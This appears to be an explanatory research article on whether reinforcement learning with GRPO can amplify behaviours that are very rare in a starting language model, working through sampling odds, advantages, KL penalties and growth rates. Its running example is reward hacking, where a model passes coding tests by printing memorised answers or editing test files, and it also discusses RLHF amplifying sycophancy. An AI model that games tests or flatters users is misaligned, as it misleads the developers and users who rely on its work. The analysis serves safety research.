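# How rare a behavior can be in a base model and still be amplified by reinforcement learning

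## How reinforcement learning changes what a language model does

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own output. The model produces many responses, a scoring rule grades them, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models apply RL late in training, mainly to improve mathematics and programming. RL reinforces only what the model samples, so its effect on rare behaviors is uncertain. Suppose a model cheats on a coding task once in 10,000 attempts, say by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers. A developer starts an RL run that will sample millions of attempts and reward every program that passes its tests. Will the cheat turn up during the run and become common? Is there a starting frequency below which the developer can stop worrying?

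An RL run can realistically include millions of attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each, or about 5.3 million responses. If all of these were coding attempts and the rate of cheating stayed at 1 in 10,000, about 530 of them would be cheats. But RL is meant to change such rates, and this one could start to rise after the first cheat that earns a reward.

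### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce a response, the software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before. A phrase of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 70 percent, therefore appears in full about once in 1,250 attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a probability distribution over complete sequences and describes reinforcement learning as moving probability from some sequences to others.

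*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual order of the training stages that shape that distribution. Pretraining fits the model to a vast amount of internet text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, after which it answers that the capital is Paris. RL usually comes next. In the form most relevant here, an automatic check supplies the reward. A script compares the model's final number with the known answer, or runs a program the model wrote against unit tests, which check that code returns the right output for a given input.

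In SFT, a person or another model writes the target text, so training can raise the probability of a response that the model itself would almost never have produced. The common RL algorithms for language models, by contrast, learn only from samples that the current model generates, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

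Developers order SFT and RL differently. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model to make R1-Zero, but for R1 it started with SFT on thousands of examples, then ran RL, a second round of SFT, and a second round of RL. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models with SFT and RL, then merging their skills into one model. Here, "starting model" means the checkpoint, or saved version, that enters the RL stage under discussion. Papers often call it the base model even when it has already had SFT.

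### One step of GRPO

Much of the research on this question uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A step of GRPO works as follows.

1. For each question, the current model generates a group of complete responses, called rollouts. DeepSeek used 64 per question in the original work and 16 for R1-Zero.
2. The check gives each rollout a reward, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
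3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the rollout's advantage: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
5. An update to the model's weights raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, more strongly the larger the advantage.

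If one of the 16 programs in a group passes its tests, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The passing program gets an advantage of 0.9375 / 0.242, or 3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. The advantages sum to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves for every group. With two possible rewards, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a success as the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. A single success in 16 therefore gets √15, each of eight successes gets 1, and each of 15 successes gets 0.26.

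A lone success thus gets a strong push, much of it from dividing by the standard deviation. Some researchers leave out the division because it inflates the weight of questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong. Without it, the lone success would have an advantage of 0.94 and each of eight successes 0.5, a much smaller difference. Lambert notes a drawback of leaving it out, which is that the questions with a single correct rollout may be the hardest ones, where the signal is most useful.

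Clipping and a KL penalty keep the update small. Clipping stops reinforcing a token once its probability has moved too far from its value when the model generated the rollout. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that this restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. Under the usual limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while for a token at 0.9 the limit is above 1 and has no effect. The DAPO team raised the upper limit to 28 percent for this reason. The KL penalty, which DAPO omits, discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient to 0.04 in the original GRPO work and to 0.001 for R1-Zero, where it also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

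### Groups with equal rewards

Suppose that all 16 programs fail. Every reward then equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations set the advantages to zero in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. Others add a small constant to the denominator, and *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that the advantages are still zero. The rewards therefore contribute nothing to the update for that group. Only the KL penalty remains, if the developer uses one, according to a lemma in *ExTra* (2026).

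The advantages are also all zero when every rollout succeeds. Suppose the cheating model cheats in one of 16 rollouts. On a problem too hard for it to solve honestly, the other 15 fail and the cheat gets an advantage of 3.87. If the problem is easy and the other 15 pass honestly, the cheat's advantage is zero because every rollout gets the same reward. So sampling a rewarded behavior does not guarantee that the update reinforces it. The model's behavior on a question with zero advantages can still change, since updates from other questions change the same weights.

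*DAPO* discards groups of answers that all receive the same reward, because they are uninformative, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards. Yue and colleagues found that this took roughly three to six times as many samples per batch as other algorithms. Discarding groups does not create successes on questions where the model produces none.

How often every output in a group gets the same reward also depends on the type of reward. A sparse reward gives credit only for complete success, while a dense reward also gives credit for partial progress. Suppose four programs pass 2, 3, 3 and 4 of ten unit tests. Under a sparse reward, all four get 0 and have no effect on the update. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and training makes the last program more likely even though it does not work. Clay and colleagues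 built two kinds of dense reward. For reproducing a sentence, the score falls as the number of single-character edits separating the output from the target rises. For a mathematics problem, a judging model gives credit for each of five intermediate steps.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) finds that, across several starting models and algorithms, rewarding a model for the share of tests its code passes does not reliably improve final performance over rewarding it only when the code passes every test.

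### What a starting rate is a rate of

The starting rate of a behavior is the probability that a single response from the starting model shows it. A rate such as once in 10,000 attempts depends on the model, the prompts, the sampling temperature and how the person counting defines the behavior.

Differences between models can be large and hard to guess. Clay and colleagues measured how often four Qwen models produced the exact wording of the film line about life and a box of chocolates. In 10,000 samples from each model, Qwen2-7B produced it 3.52 percent of the time, Qwen3-1.7B 0.48 percent, Qwen2-1.5B 0.31 percent, and Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, never.

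How often a model produces a behavior can also depend heavily on the prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems on which the same model, OpenAI's Codex, passed the tests with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. An average would hide such differences. For example, a cheating rate of 1 in 10,000 across a thousand prompts could mean 1 in 10,000 on each prompt, or 1 in 10 on a single prompt and never on the rest. Training would go very differently in these two cases because GRPO forms each group from responses to the same prompt.

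Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before sampling. Values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely, and values above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose the cheat depends on one choice between two tokens, and the model gives the cheating token a probability of 1 in 1,000 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.6, that probability falls to about 1 in 100,000. Top-p sampling at 0.95, often used alongside temperature, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least 95 percent, so here it would remove the cheating token. Yue and colleagues evaluated their models at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, which is reasonable for measuring reasoning, but DeepSeek sampled its R1-Zero rollouts at temperature 1. Someone who looked for rare behavior under the evaluation settings would be measuring a different distribution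 from the one sampled in a training run like DeepSeek's.

The definition of a behavior may affect its estimated probability more than anything else. The probability of a behavior is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that count as instances of it. An exact sentence covers only one string, perhaps with a little text around it, while "cheating in any form" covers every program that prints memorized answers, every edit to the test file and every other trick, in every possible wording. Each of these responses may be extremely rare even when the category as a whole is not. A reward for passing the tests does not depend on wording, so the broad category is usually the relevant one for an RL run.

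### Pass@k

Researchers usually describe rare success with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples succeeds. If each independent sample succeeds with a known probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the Codex problem with p = 0.005, pass@1 is half a percent and pass@100 is 39 percent.

In practice p is unknown. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, because the chance of k failures is a curved function of p and errors in the estimate do not cancel. Chen and colleagues gave an estimator without this bias. Draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, and count the c that succeed. Then work out what share of all possible selections of k samples from the n would contain no success, and subtract it from 1:

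pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten samples, two successes and k = 3, there are 120 possible selections, of which 56 contain no success. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. The simple formula with p = 0.2 would have given 0.49.

Pass@k has two limitations when k is large. If n equals k, the estimate for a single problem is 1 if any sample succeeded and 0 otherwise. The estimator also assumes that the samples are independent draws from the same model on the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains. The first update of an RL run breaks this condition because it changes the model. Pass@k therefore describes a fixed model under repeated sampling, and predicts a training run only until the weights have changed appreciably. Yue and colleagues extended the measure from code to every task with a checkable reward, and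 found that starting models overtake their RL-trained versions when k is large.

### Three questions inside the word "threshold"

A claim that RL cannot amplify behaviors below some threshold may concern any of three things. One is discovery, or whether training ever samples a rewarded instance of the behavior. Discovery depends on the behavior's starting rate and on the sampling budget, which is the total number of rollouts. For any starting rate above zero, a larger budget makes discovery more likely, so a threshold stated without a budget is incomplete.

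Amplification is the rise in a behavior's rate as training reinforces sampled instances of it. It depends on the rewards of the other rollouts in the group, clipping, the KL penalty and which competing responses also earn reward, so a behavior can be sampled many times without becoming more common.

Whether a behavior becomes common also depends on how fast it grows and how many steps remain after it first appears in training. A behavior may be growing and still be rare when the run stops.

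The film quotation experiment shows why the distinction is useful. Clay and colleagues trained the four Qwen models with a sparse reward for the exact line. Qwen3-8B never produced it before or after training. The rate rose from 0.31 to 0.71 percent for Qwen2-1.5B, from 0.48 to 10 percent for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 3.52 to 99.9 percent for Qwen2-7B. Clay and colleagues describe a strict threshold, with Qwen2-7B above it and Qwen3-1.7B below. Qwen3-8B may well have failed to discover the line. That explanation is doubtful for Qwen3-1.7B, whose rate rose about twentyfold and might have risen further in a longer run. The models also differ in more than their starting rates, so these results do not establish a general cutoff between 0.48 and 3.52 percent.

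## The chance that training ever samples the behavior

### The odds of a single sighting

Suppose a behavior has a starting rate p and training draws N rollouts. If the rollouts are independent and the rate stays at p, the pass@k formula, with the whole run as k, gives the chance of at least one sighting:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, which gives a simpler form:

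P ≈ 1 − exp(−pN).

The chance that training ever samples a behavior depends almost entirely on pN, the expected number of times it appears, where p is the behavior's probability per sample and N is the number of samples. A behavior half as common therefore needs about twice as many samples to have the same chance of appearing.

A small training run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step produces 51,200 rollouts. A behavior that occurs in 0.1 percent of rollouts should appear about 51 times, and the chance that it never appears is negligible. At 1 in 10,000, the rate of the cheat in the opening example, the behavior should appear about five times and has a 99.4 percent chance of appearing at least once. That chance falls to 40 percent at 1 in 100,000 and 5 percent at 1 in a million.

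Sampling therefore sets a floor near 1/N on the behavior's rate, but the cutoff is gradual. At a rate of exactly 1/N, the behavior appears once on average, and the chance that it appears at all is 63 percent. In the run of 51,200 samples, that chance falls from 95 percent to 5 percent as the rate falls nearly sixtyfold, from 1 in 17,000 to 1 in a million. A behavior well below the floor can still appear by luck, and repeating the run makes this more likely. If a developer repeats this run 20 times from the same starting model, the chance that at least one run samples the one-in-a-million behavior is 64 percent.

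The floor also depends on how many rollouts a run samples, which varies widely. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, describes a run of 500 steps with 1,280 rollouts per step. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) lists mathematics runs of 1,000 steps with 4,096 rollouts per step, and a run on a very small model of 1,500 steps with 32,768 rollouts per step. The table applies the formula to each run size.

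| Run | Total rollouts | Chance of a sighting at 1 in 1 million | Chance at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps of 256 | 51,200 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 500 steps of 1,280 | 640,000 | 47% | 6% |
| 1,000 steps of 4,096 | 4.1 million | 98% | 34% |
| 1,500 steps of 32,768 | 49.2 million | over 99.9% | 99% |

When calculating the chance of discovery, p should be the rate of rewarded instances of the behavior. If only half of the model's attempts to cheat pass the tests, p is half the rate of attempts.

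### Why most groups carry no information about a rare behavior

GRPO learns from differences within a group, so one can also ask how often a group of G rollouts contains the behavior in some rollouts and not in others. Subtracting the chance that none show it and the chance that all do gives

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

When p is small, the last term is negligible and the result is close to Gp. The run of 51,200 rollouts has 3,200 groups of 16. A behavior with a rate of 0.1 percent would appear in about 51 of them, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear in about five. Larger groups hardly help if the total number of rollouts stays the same, because a group of 64 is about four times as likely to contain the behavior but there are only a quarter as many groups.

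If the behavior is the only way to earn the reward, all rollouts in a group without it get the same reward, so their advantages are zero. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many rollouts a prompt needs to produce both a success and a failure. The average is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1, where p is the success rate. That is 3 rollouts at a success rate of 50 percent and about 100 at 1 percent. At 1 percent, a group needs about 229 rollouts for a 90 percent chance of containing both. At 1 in 10,000, the same formulas give an average of 10,000 rollouts, and a group needs about 23,000 for a 90 percent chance.

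Groups in which every rollout fails and earns the same reward are common even on ordinary training problems. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with eight rollouts per prompt, and the share of prompts on which all eight failed peaked near 95 percent early in the run. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a share of roughly 90 percent at the start of training on a sparse-reward task. In both cases the share fell as the model improved, because successes on some prompts changed the weights the model uses on all of them.

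Some developers now give hard prompts more rollouts. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of two questions with eight rollouts each, where the easier question is cut to four and the harder one is raised to 12. The method in *Knapsack RL* sometimes assigns 93 rollouts to one problem without raising the total. The extra rollouts make training more likely to sample a rare behavior on hard prompts, where a cheat would also face the least competition from honest solutions. However, *Knapsack RL* weights each prompt by an estimate of how much an update would improve it, p(1 − p)², where p is the success rate. This weight peaks at a success rate of one third and approaches zero for very rare successes, so a prompt with a one-in-10,000 success rate gets little priority.

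### Updates that happen without the behavior

A group can also have mixed rewards and still miss the behavior in question. Suppose the model solves a problem honestly about half the time and cheats in 0.1 percent of its responses, and both earn the reward. Most groups will contain honest successes, failures and no cheat. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derived the probability of such a group. If μ is the chance of any rewarded response and τ the chance of the rare one, it is

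(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G.

With μ at 50 percent and τ at 0.1 percent, the chance that a group changes the model without having sampled the cheat is 50 percent for groups of two, 98 percent for groups of 16 and 36 percent for groups of 1,024. The chance is lower for very small groups because their rewards are often equal, which produces no update, and for very large groups because they usually include the cheat. Commonly used sizes lie in between, where nearly every group changes the model without having sampled the cheat.

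Reinforcing the honest solutions that training samples can make an unsampled cheat rarer. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability those solutions gain must come from other responses, including rewarded ones that the group missed. Plyusov and colleagues simulated this with a policy that chooses among 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size. But at intermediate sizes, most of the correct actions lost probability to a few that training had sampled early. With groups of 131,072, almost no correct actions lost probability.

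In the simulation, each action has its own adjustable score, so reinforcing one can only lower the probability of the others. A language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so training on one could raise the probability of similar ones. Plyusov and colleagues therefore treat the simulation as a guide to the pattern, but not to the group sizes at which it would occur in a language model. Still, the simulation casts doubt on the assumption that p stays constant until the behavior is first sampled. If p changes, the expected number of times the behavior is sampled is the sum of p's values across all rollouts. For a behavior that starts at 1 in 50,000 and becomes half as likely every 50 steps, that number would be about 0.35 in the 200-step run, compared with about 1 if p stayed constant.

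### The same average on different prompts

An average cheating rate of 0.01 percent over 1,000 prompts can come from a single prompt on which the model cheats 10 percent of the time. With groups of 16 samples, the first group drawn for that prompt has an 81 percent chance of containing at least one cheat. The run of 3,200 groups uses each prompt about three times, which raises the chance to 99.4 percent.

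If the model instead cheats 0.01 percent of the time on every prompt, the chance of sampling at least one cheat over the whole run is also 99.4 percent, but the chance in any single group is only 0.16 percent. The run would produce about five isolated cheats, probably on five different prompts. In the concentrated case, a group on the vulnerable prompt contains 1.6 cheats on average, and training returns to the same prompt later. Training is about equally likely to sample the behavior in both cases, but the cheats are spread very differently across groups and updates, which affects whether the behavior then grows.

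Concentrating a behavior in a few prompts can also make training less likely to sample it, if a run uses only part of a large prompt pool. Suppose the model cheats half the time on one prompt in 5,000, so the average is again 0.01 percent. A run that draws 3,200 prompts at random has only a 47 percent chance of including a vulnerable one, whereas the average rate would suggest a 99.4 percent chance of sampling a cheat. *Knowing When to Ask* is an example of a run that used only part of its pool. Its 500 steps used 128,000 different prompts out of 170,000, with five rollouts for each, so a prompt that showed no cheat in its five rollouts was not sampled again.

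The probability should therefore be calculated for each prompt before averaging. *I-SDPO* (2026) does this for groups in which every rollout fails, averaging (1 − p)^G over the prompts. At G = 16, the chance of such a group is 18.5 percent for a prompt with a 10 percent success rate and 0.33 percent for a prompt with a 30 percent success rate.

### What theory says about the cost of finding a response

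Theoretical work describes the same problem in terms of coverage, which is how much probability the starting model gives to high-reward responses. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the expected number of samples until the first optimal response, averaged over prompts. For a prompt where the model gives an optimal response with probability p, that number is 1/p. If p is 50 percent on one prompt and 1 in 10,000 on another, the average success rate is about 25 percent, but the average number of samples needed is 5,001.

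Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that, in general, no algorithm can avoid this wait under three assumptions. First, training keeps the network's internal features fixed and can only reweight the starting model's responses according to a linear score of those features. Second, the algorithm learns about the model by drawing samples, either from the starting model or from any reweighted version. Third, the algorithm's goal is to come close to the best achievable reward after subtracting a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

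The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response. If the starting model produces a response once in 10,000 attempts and the best policy produces it half the time, the coefficient is at least 5,000. The theorem states that on some tasks, any algorithm must either check the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. The number of samples can be lower if the KL penalty is strong or the model has few features. In the proof, the reward depends on finding one hidden response. An algorithm can search blindly through the possible reweightings, which takes time exponential in the number of features, or it can sample from the starting model until the response appears.

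The bound applies to the number of samples, but the number of reward checks can be much smaller. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that generates many responses but checks only those whose features differ enough from the ones it has already checked. The number of samples it needs grows with the coverage coefficient, but the number of reward checks doesn't. This helps when each check takes a lot of work, such as when a person must read a proof. GRPO lacks this advantage because it checks every rollout.

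An algorithm can need much less sampling if it can return to a partial response and explore from there. The amount then depends on the largest increase in probability needed at any single token. If the best policy doubles the probability of each of 20 tokens, the whole response becomes about a million times more likely, but no single token needs more than a factor of two. This result requires the further assumption that the best policy also has the linear form at each token. Standard GRPO does not explore this way, because it generates each rollout from the beginning.

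In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) also related the number of reward checks needed in training to the starting model. They studied a setting with fixed features and one correct response per prompt. If the starting model gives that response with probability α, the number of checks grows in proportion to 1/α. If the model does no better than random guessing on a prompt, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. The paper summarizes variation across prompts with a quantile, which is the probability of a correct response exceeded on all but the hardest few percent of prompts. On 500 mathematics problems, the post-trained Qwen3-8B had higher quantiles than its base model over most of the range, but both were at zero on the hardest problems. With a finite number of samples, the estimate may be zero even when the true rate is slightly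 positive.

Training can also fail when coverage is good at the start. Huang and colleagues constructed a problem on which the starting model needs at most six samples on average to find an optimal response. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method from which GRPO descends, drives that response's probability to nearly zero early in training, even as the average reward rises. Recovery can then take exponentially many steps. The calculation uses exact gradients, so bad luck in sampling does not cause the failure. A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent it, but repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy does. The starting rate is therefore a much more reliable guide to the odds of sampling the behavior early in a run than later.

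### Coverage and the pretraining loss

Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy loss, which measures how well the model predicts the next token. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that coverage is a better guide to success after pretraining. A model has good coverage at a given number N if responses drawn from a target distribution are rarely at least N times less likely under the model than under the target. They prove that coverage at N determines how well best-of-N sampling works, where one draws N responses and keeps the best.

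Cross-entropy can mislead because it averages the logarithm of that ratio over all responses, so a few responses with almost no probability can dominate it. In an experiment on a graph reasoning task, the model's KL divergence from the data, which tracks cross-entropy, improved throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did. The experiment did not include RL, and Chen and colleagues note that the minimal conditions for RL to succeed are still unknown. They assume that the pretraining data contain good responses to the task and that the prompts are the same in pretraining and post-training.

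In one of their examples, an event has a small probability in the data and happens not to occur in the training sample. The fitted model gives it probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite. Coverage is still good, because the missing event accounts for only a tiny share of the target distribution. A model can therefore have excellent coverage of its training data overall and still give a particular rare behavior zero probability. A model with low loss can also give some probability to a rare behavior that the developer doesn't want.

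The theorems also apply to all rewarded responses together, rather than to each kind separately. If honest solutions and cheats earn the same reward, a model that solves most problems honestly has good coverage whether its cheating rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. Applying the theory to cheating requires either prompts where only the cheat earns the reward or a separate calculation for the cheat, like the one in *F-GRPO*.

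The sampling bounds for complete responses do not apply to dense rewards, which can guide training before the first success. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that rewarding each correct token removes the need for exponentially many samples in their model. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues uses a single prompt, so it does not account for transfer from easier problems. In an actual run, updates from thousands of other prompts may raise the success rate on a hard prompt before any success on it has been sampled.

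## How a sampled behavior spreads or dies out

### One behavior against one rival

Once training has sampled a behavior, whether it spreads depends on whether it receives more reward than the responses it competes with. The simplest model has one prompt and two behaviors, a cheat with probability π and a rival with probability 1 − π. The policy is a softmax, so each behavior has an adjustable score and a probability proportional to e raised to that score. The cheat's score minus the rival's equals the cheat's log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of π/(1 − π). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50 percent, −4.6 to 1 percent and −9.2 to 0.01 percent.

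A policy gradient step changes each score by the learning rate η, times the behavior's probability, times the gap between its reward and the average reward. If the cheat earns Δ more than its rival, its reward is (1 − π)Δ above the average and the rival's is πΔ below it. The cheat's score therefore rises by ηΔπ(1 − π) and the rival's falls by the same amount, so in one step

change in log-odds = 2ηΔ π(1 − π).

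The factor π is there because training reinforces the cheat only when the model samples it. The factor 1 − π is there because the cheat has no advantage when every response is a cheat.

Suppose 2ηΔ equals 1. In one step, a cheat at 50 percent gains 0.25 in log-odds and rises to 56 percent. A cheat at 1 percent gains 0.01 and rises only to 1.01 percent. A cheat at 0.01 percent grows by one part in 10,000 relative to its current rate. Growth speeds up as the cheat spreads, so its rate looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply.

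If the cheat earns less reward than its rival, Δ is negative and the same equation describes its decline, which slows as the cheat gets rarer. When 2ηΔ is −1, a behavior falls from 1 percent to 0.09 percent in about 1,000 steps, and to 0.01 percent in about 10,000. In this model, punishing a behavior makes it rare but doesn't remove it, so a later run that rewards it can start from what is left.

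### Three waiting times

We calculated from the growth equation how long a rare behavior takes to become common. The waiting times below depend on how the algorithm scales its advantages.

With raw advantages (reward minus the group average), a rare behavior's probability π grows by about 2ηΔπ² per step. The behavior therefore takes about 1/(2ηΔπ₀) steps to become common, where π₀ is its starting probability. Halving π₀ roughly doubles that time.

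GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation. If the cheat is the only source of reward and groups are large, the standard deviation is Δ√(π(1 − π)), and the log-odds rise by 2η√(π(1 − π)) per step. This rate doesn't depend on the reward gap Δ, and the number of steps before the cheat becomes common grows as 1/√π₀.

In a third case, the log-odds rise by the same amount at every step, so the wait grows only as log(1/π₀). *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) notes that natural gradient ascent has this property. This method adjusts each update for how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. The result is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a fitter type spreads through a population.

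The table gives the number of steps to reach 50 percent when the constant in each law (2ηΔ, 2η or the fixed rise per step) equals 1. Actual constants differ between runs, so the useful comparison is within each column.

| Starting rate | Raw advantages | Divided by standard deviation | Constant rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 200 | 9.2 |
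| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 2,000 | 13.8 |

Lowering the starting rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent multiplies the wait by about 100 under the first law, 10 under the second and 2 under the third. None of the laws has a rate below which growth stops, but a run of fixed length still has a practical cutoff, which depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and the reward gap.

The laws also help to interpret the film quotation experiment, in which Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48 to 10 percent. Under all three, training would have stopped more than halfway through the time needed to reach 50 percent: 94 percent of the way through under the first law, 81 percent under the second and 59 percent under the third.

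The square-root law fails once a behavior is so rare that it appears in only a few groups. By the formula for two possible rewards, a lone success in a group of G rollouts gets an advantage of √(G − 1), however rare the behavior is. Making the behavior rarer still therefore reduces the number of groups that contain it without increasing the advantage in each one. The wait is again proportional to 1/π₀, though shorter than with raw advantages by a factor of about √G. With groups of 16, lowering π₀ from 1 percent to 0.01 percent multiplies the wait by about 80.

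The square-root law also fails when other responses earn the reward. If honest solutions succeed half the time, the standard deviation of a group's rewards is about 0.5 whether or not the group contains a cheat. A cheat that always passes then gets an advantage of about 1, and the time it takes to become common is proportional to 1/π₀.

### Where language models depart from the sketch

The sketch gives each behavior its own score, so it leaves out the effects of shared weights. In a language model, an update on one prompt can make a behavior more or less likely on another, even when none of the responses sampled for the first prompt showed that behavior. A response also consists of many tokens, most of which it shares with other responses.

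Clipping limits how fast a behavior can spread. At the usual limit of 20 percent per batch, a cheat that depends on one token would need about 47 increases of that size for its probability to rise from 0.01 to 50 percent. This is a rough minimum, since a single update can overshoot the limit.

The optimizer also affects how quickly a rare behavior spreads. Adam, the usual choice, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a small but consistent gradient can move a weight almost as far as a large one. This could help a rare behavior spread sooner if noise from other prompts doesn't overwhelm its gradient. Adam also averages over past gradients, so a gradient keeps affecting the weights for some steps after the samples that produced it. Experiments that plant words at known rates and measure how long they take to become common are a more direct guide to how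 quickly behaviors spread in real models.

### How far the reward can lift a rare behavior

The growth equation has no KL penalty. With one, training has a destination short of certainty, and Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use its standard formula. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives response y the probability

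π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. For two behaviors, this adds Δ/β to the starting log-odds. A rare behavior therefore reaches even odds with its rival when

Δ = β ln((1 − π₀)/π₀).

A behavior that starts at a rate of 1 in 10,000 needs a reward gap of 9.2 (the natural logarithm of 10,000) times the penalty coefficient. Taken at face value, DeepSeek's published penalties imply a gap of 0.37 at the original GRPO setting of 0.04 and about 0.009 at the R1-Zero setting of 0.001. A starting rate of 1 in a million raises these gaps by half. Passing a test rather than failing it usually changes the reward by 1, so penalties this weak would not keep such behaviors rare.

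Stronger penalties can keep a rare behavior rare, but the transition is abrupt. With a reward gap of 1, a behavior that starts at 1 in 10,000 ends at 1.5 percent when the penalty strength β is 0.2, at 69 percent when β is 0.1, and above 99.9 percent when β is 0.05. Li and Liu cite this effect as one reason reward training can seem to change behavior suddenly. A developer who halves the penalty could mistake the resulting increase for a new ability.

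The formula gives the optimum over all possible responses, whether or not training would ever sample them. A softmax gives almost every string some probability, so Li and Liu argue that the useful boundary is what a model can produce within a realistic budget, which they call its accessible support. Some behaviors in the accessible support are rare but appear under repeated sampling. Other behaviors require several unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling will not reliably reach them even if, according to the formula, the reward would make them common.

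Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same optimum to whole categories of response. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's false belief, and RLHF is RL with a reward learned from people's choices between responses. They prove that the change in any behavior's rate equals its covariance, under the starting model, with exp(r/β), divided by Z. For a behavior that each response either shows or doesn't, with starting rate p, the change is

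p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among responses that show the behavior and m₀ is the average among the rest. The behavior spreads if m₁ is larger. Shapira and colleagues found such gaps in favor of sycophancy on many prompts, and the gaps led to changes in behavior in all the configurations they tested.

Under weak optimization (large β), a behavior becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of other responses. Under strong optimization (small β), a few very high rewards can outweigh a low average. Suppose 1 percent of attempts at a trick earn a reward of 10 and the rest earn nothing, while every other response earns 1. The trick's average reward is only 0.1, and at β = 10 the best policy uses it less than the starting model did. At β = 1, the average of exp(reward/β) is about 221 for the trick (m₁) and 2.7 for other responses (m₀), so the trick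 becomes far more common. Measuring a suspect behavior's average reward before training can therefore lead to the wrong prediction about whether it will become more or less common.

Best-of-n selection has a much tighter limit. Shapira and colleagues show that it multiplies a response's probability by nqⁿ⁻¹, where q is the response's reward quantile, the share of responses that score no higher. Since q is at most 1, the multiplier is at most n. The same limit follows from counting, because a behavior with rate p appears np times on average among the n candidates, and selection can only choose from those. With n = 16, a behavior at 1 in 10,000 can reach at most 0.16 percent.

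The limit applies to a single round of selection. Suppose a developer repeatedly trains the model to match its own best-of-16 outputs. If the behavior always scores highest, its frequency rises from 0.01 percent to 0.16, 2.5, 34 and 99.9 percent over four rounds. While the behavior is rare, each round multiplies its frequency by nearly the same factor, as under the constant-rise law.

### When several behaviors earn the reward

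In 2026 the research group Geodesic published toy models with more than one successful behavior. In the first model, two behaviors earn the same reward and a third earns less. Both successful behaviors gain on the third, but the initially more common one gains faster because each behavior's score changes in proportion to its probability.
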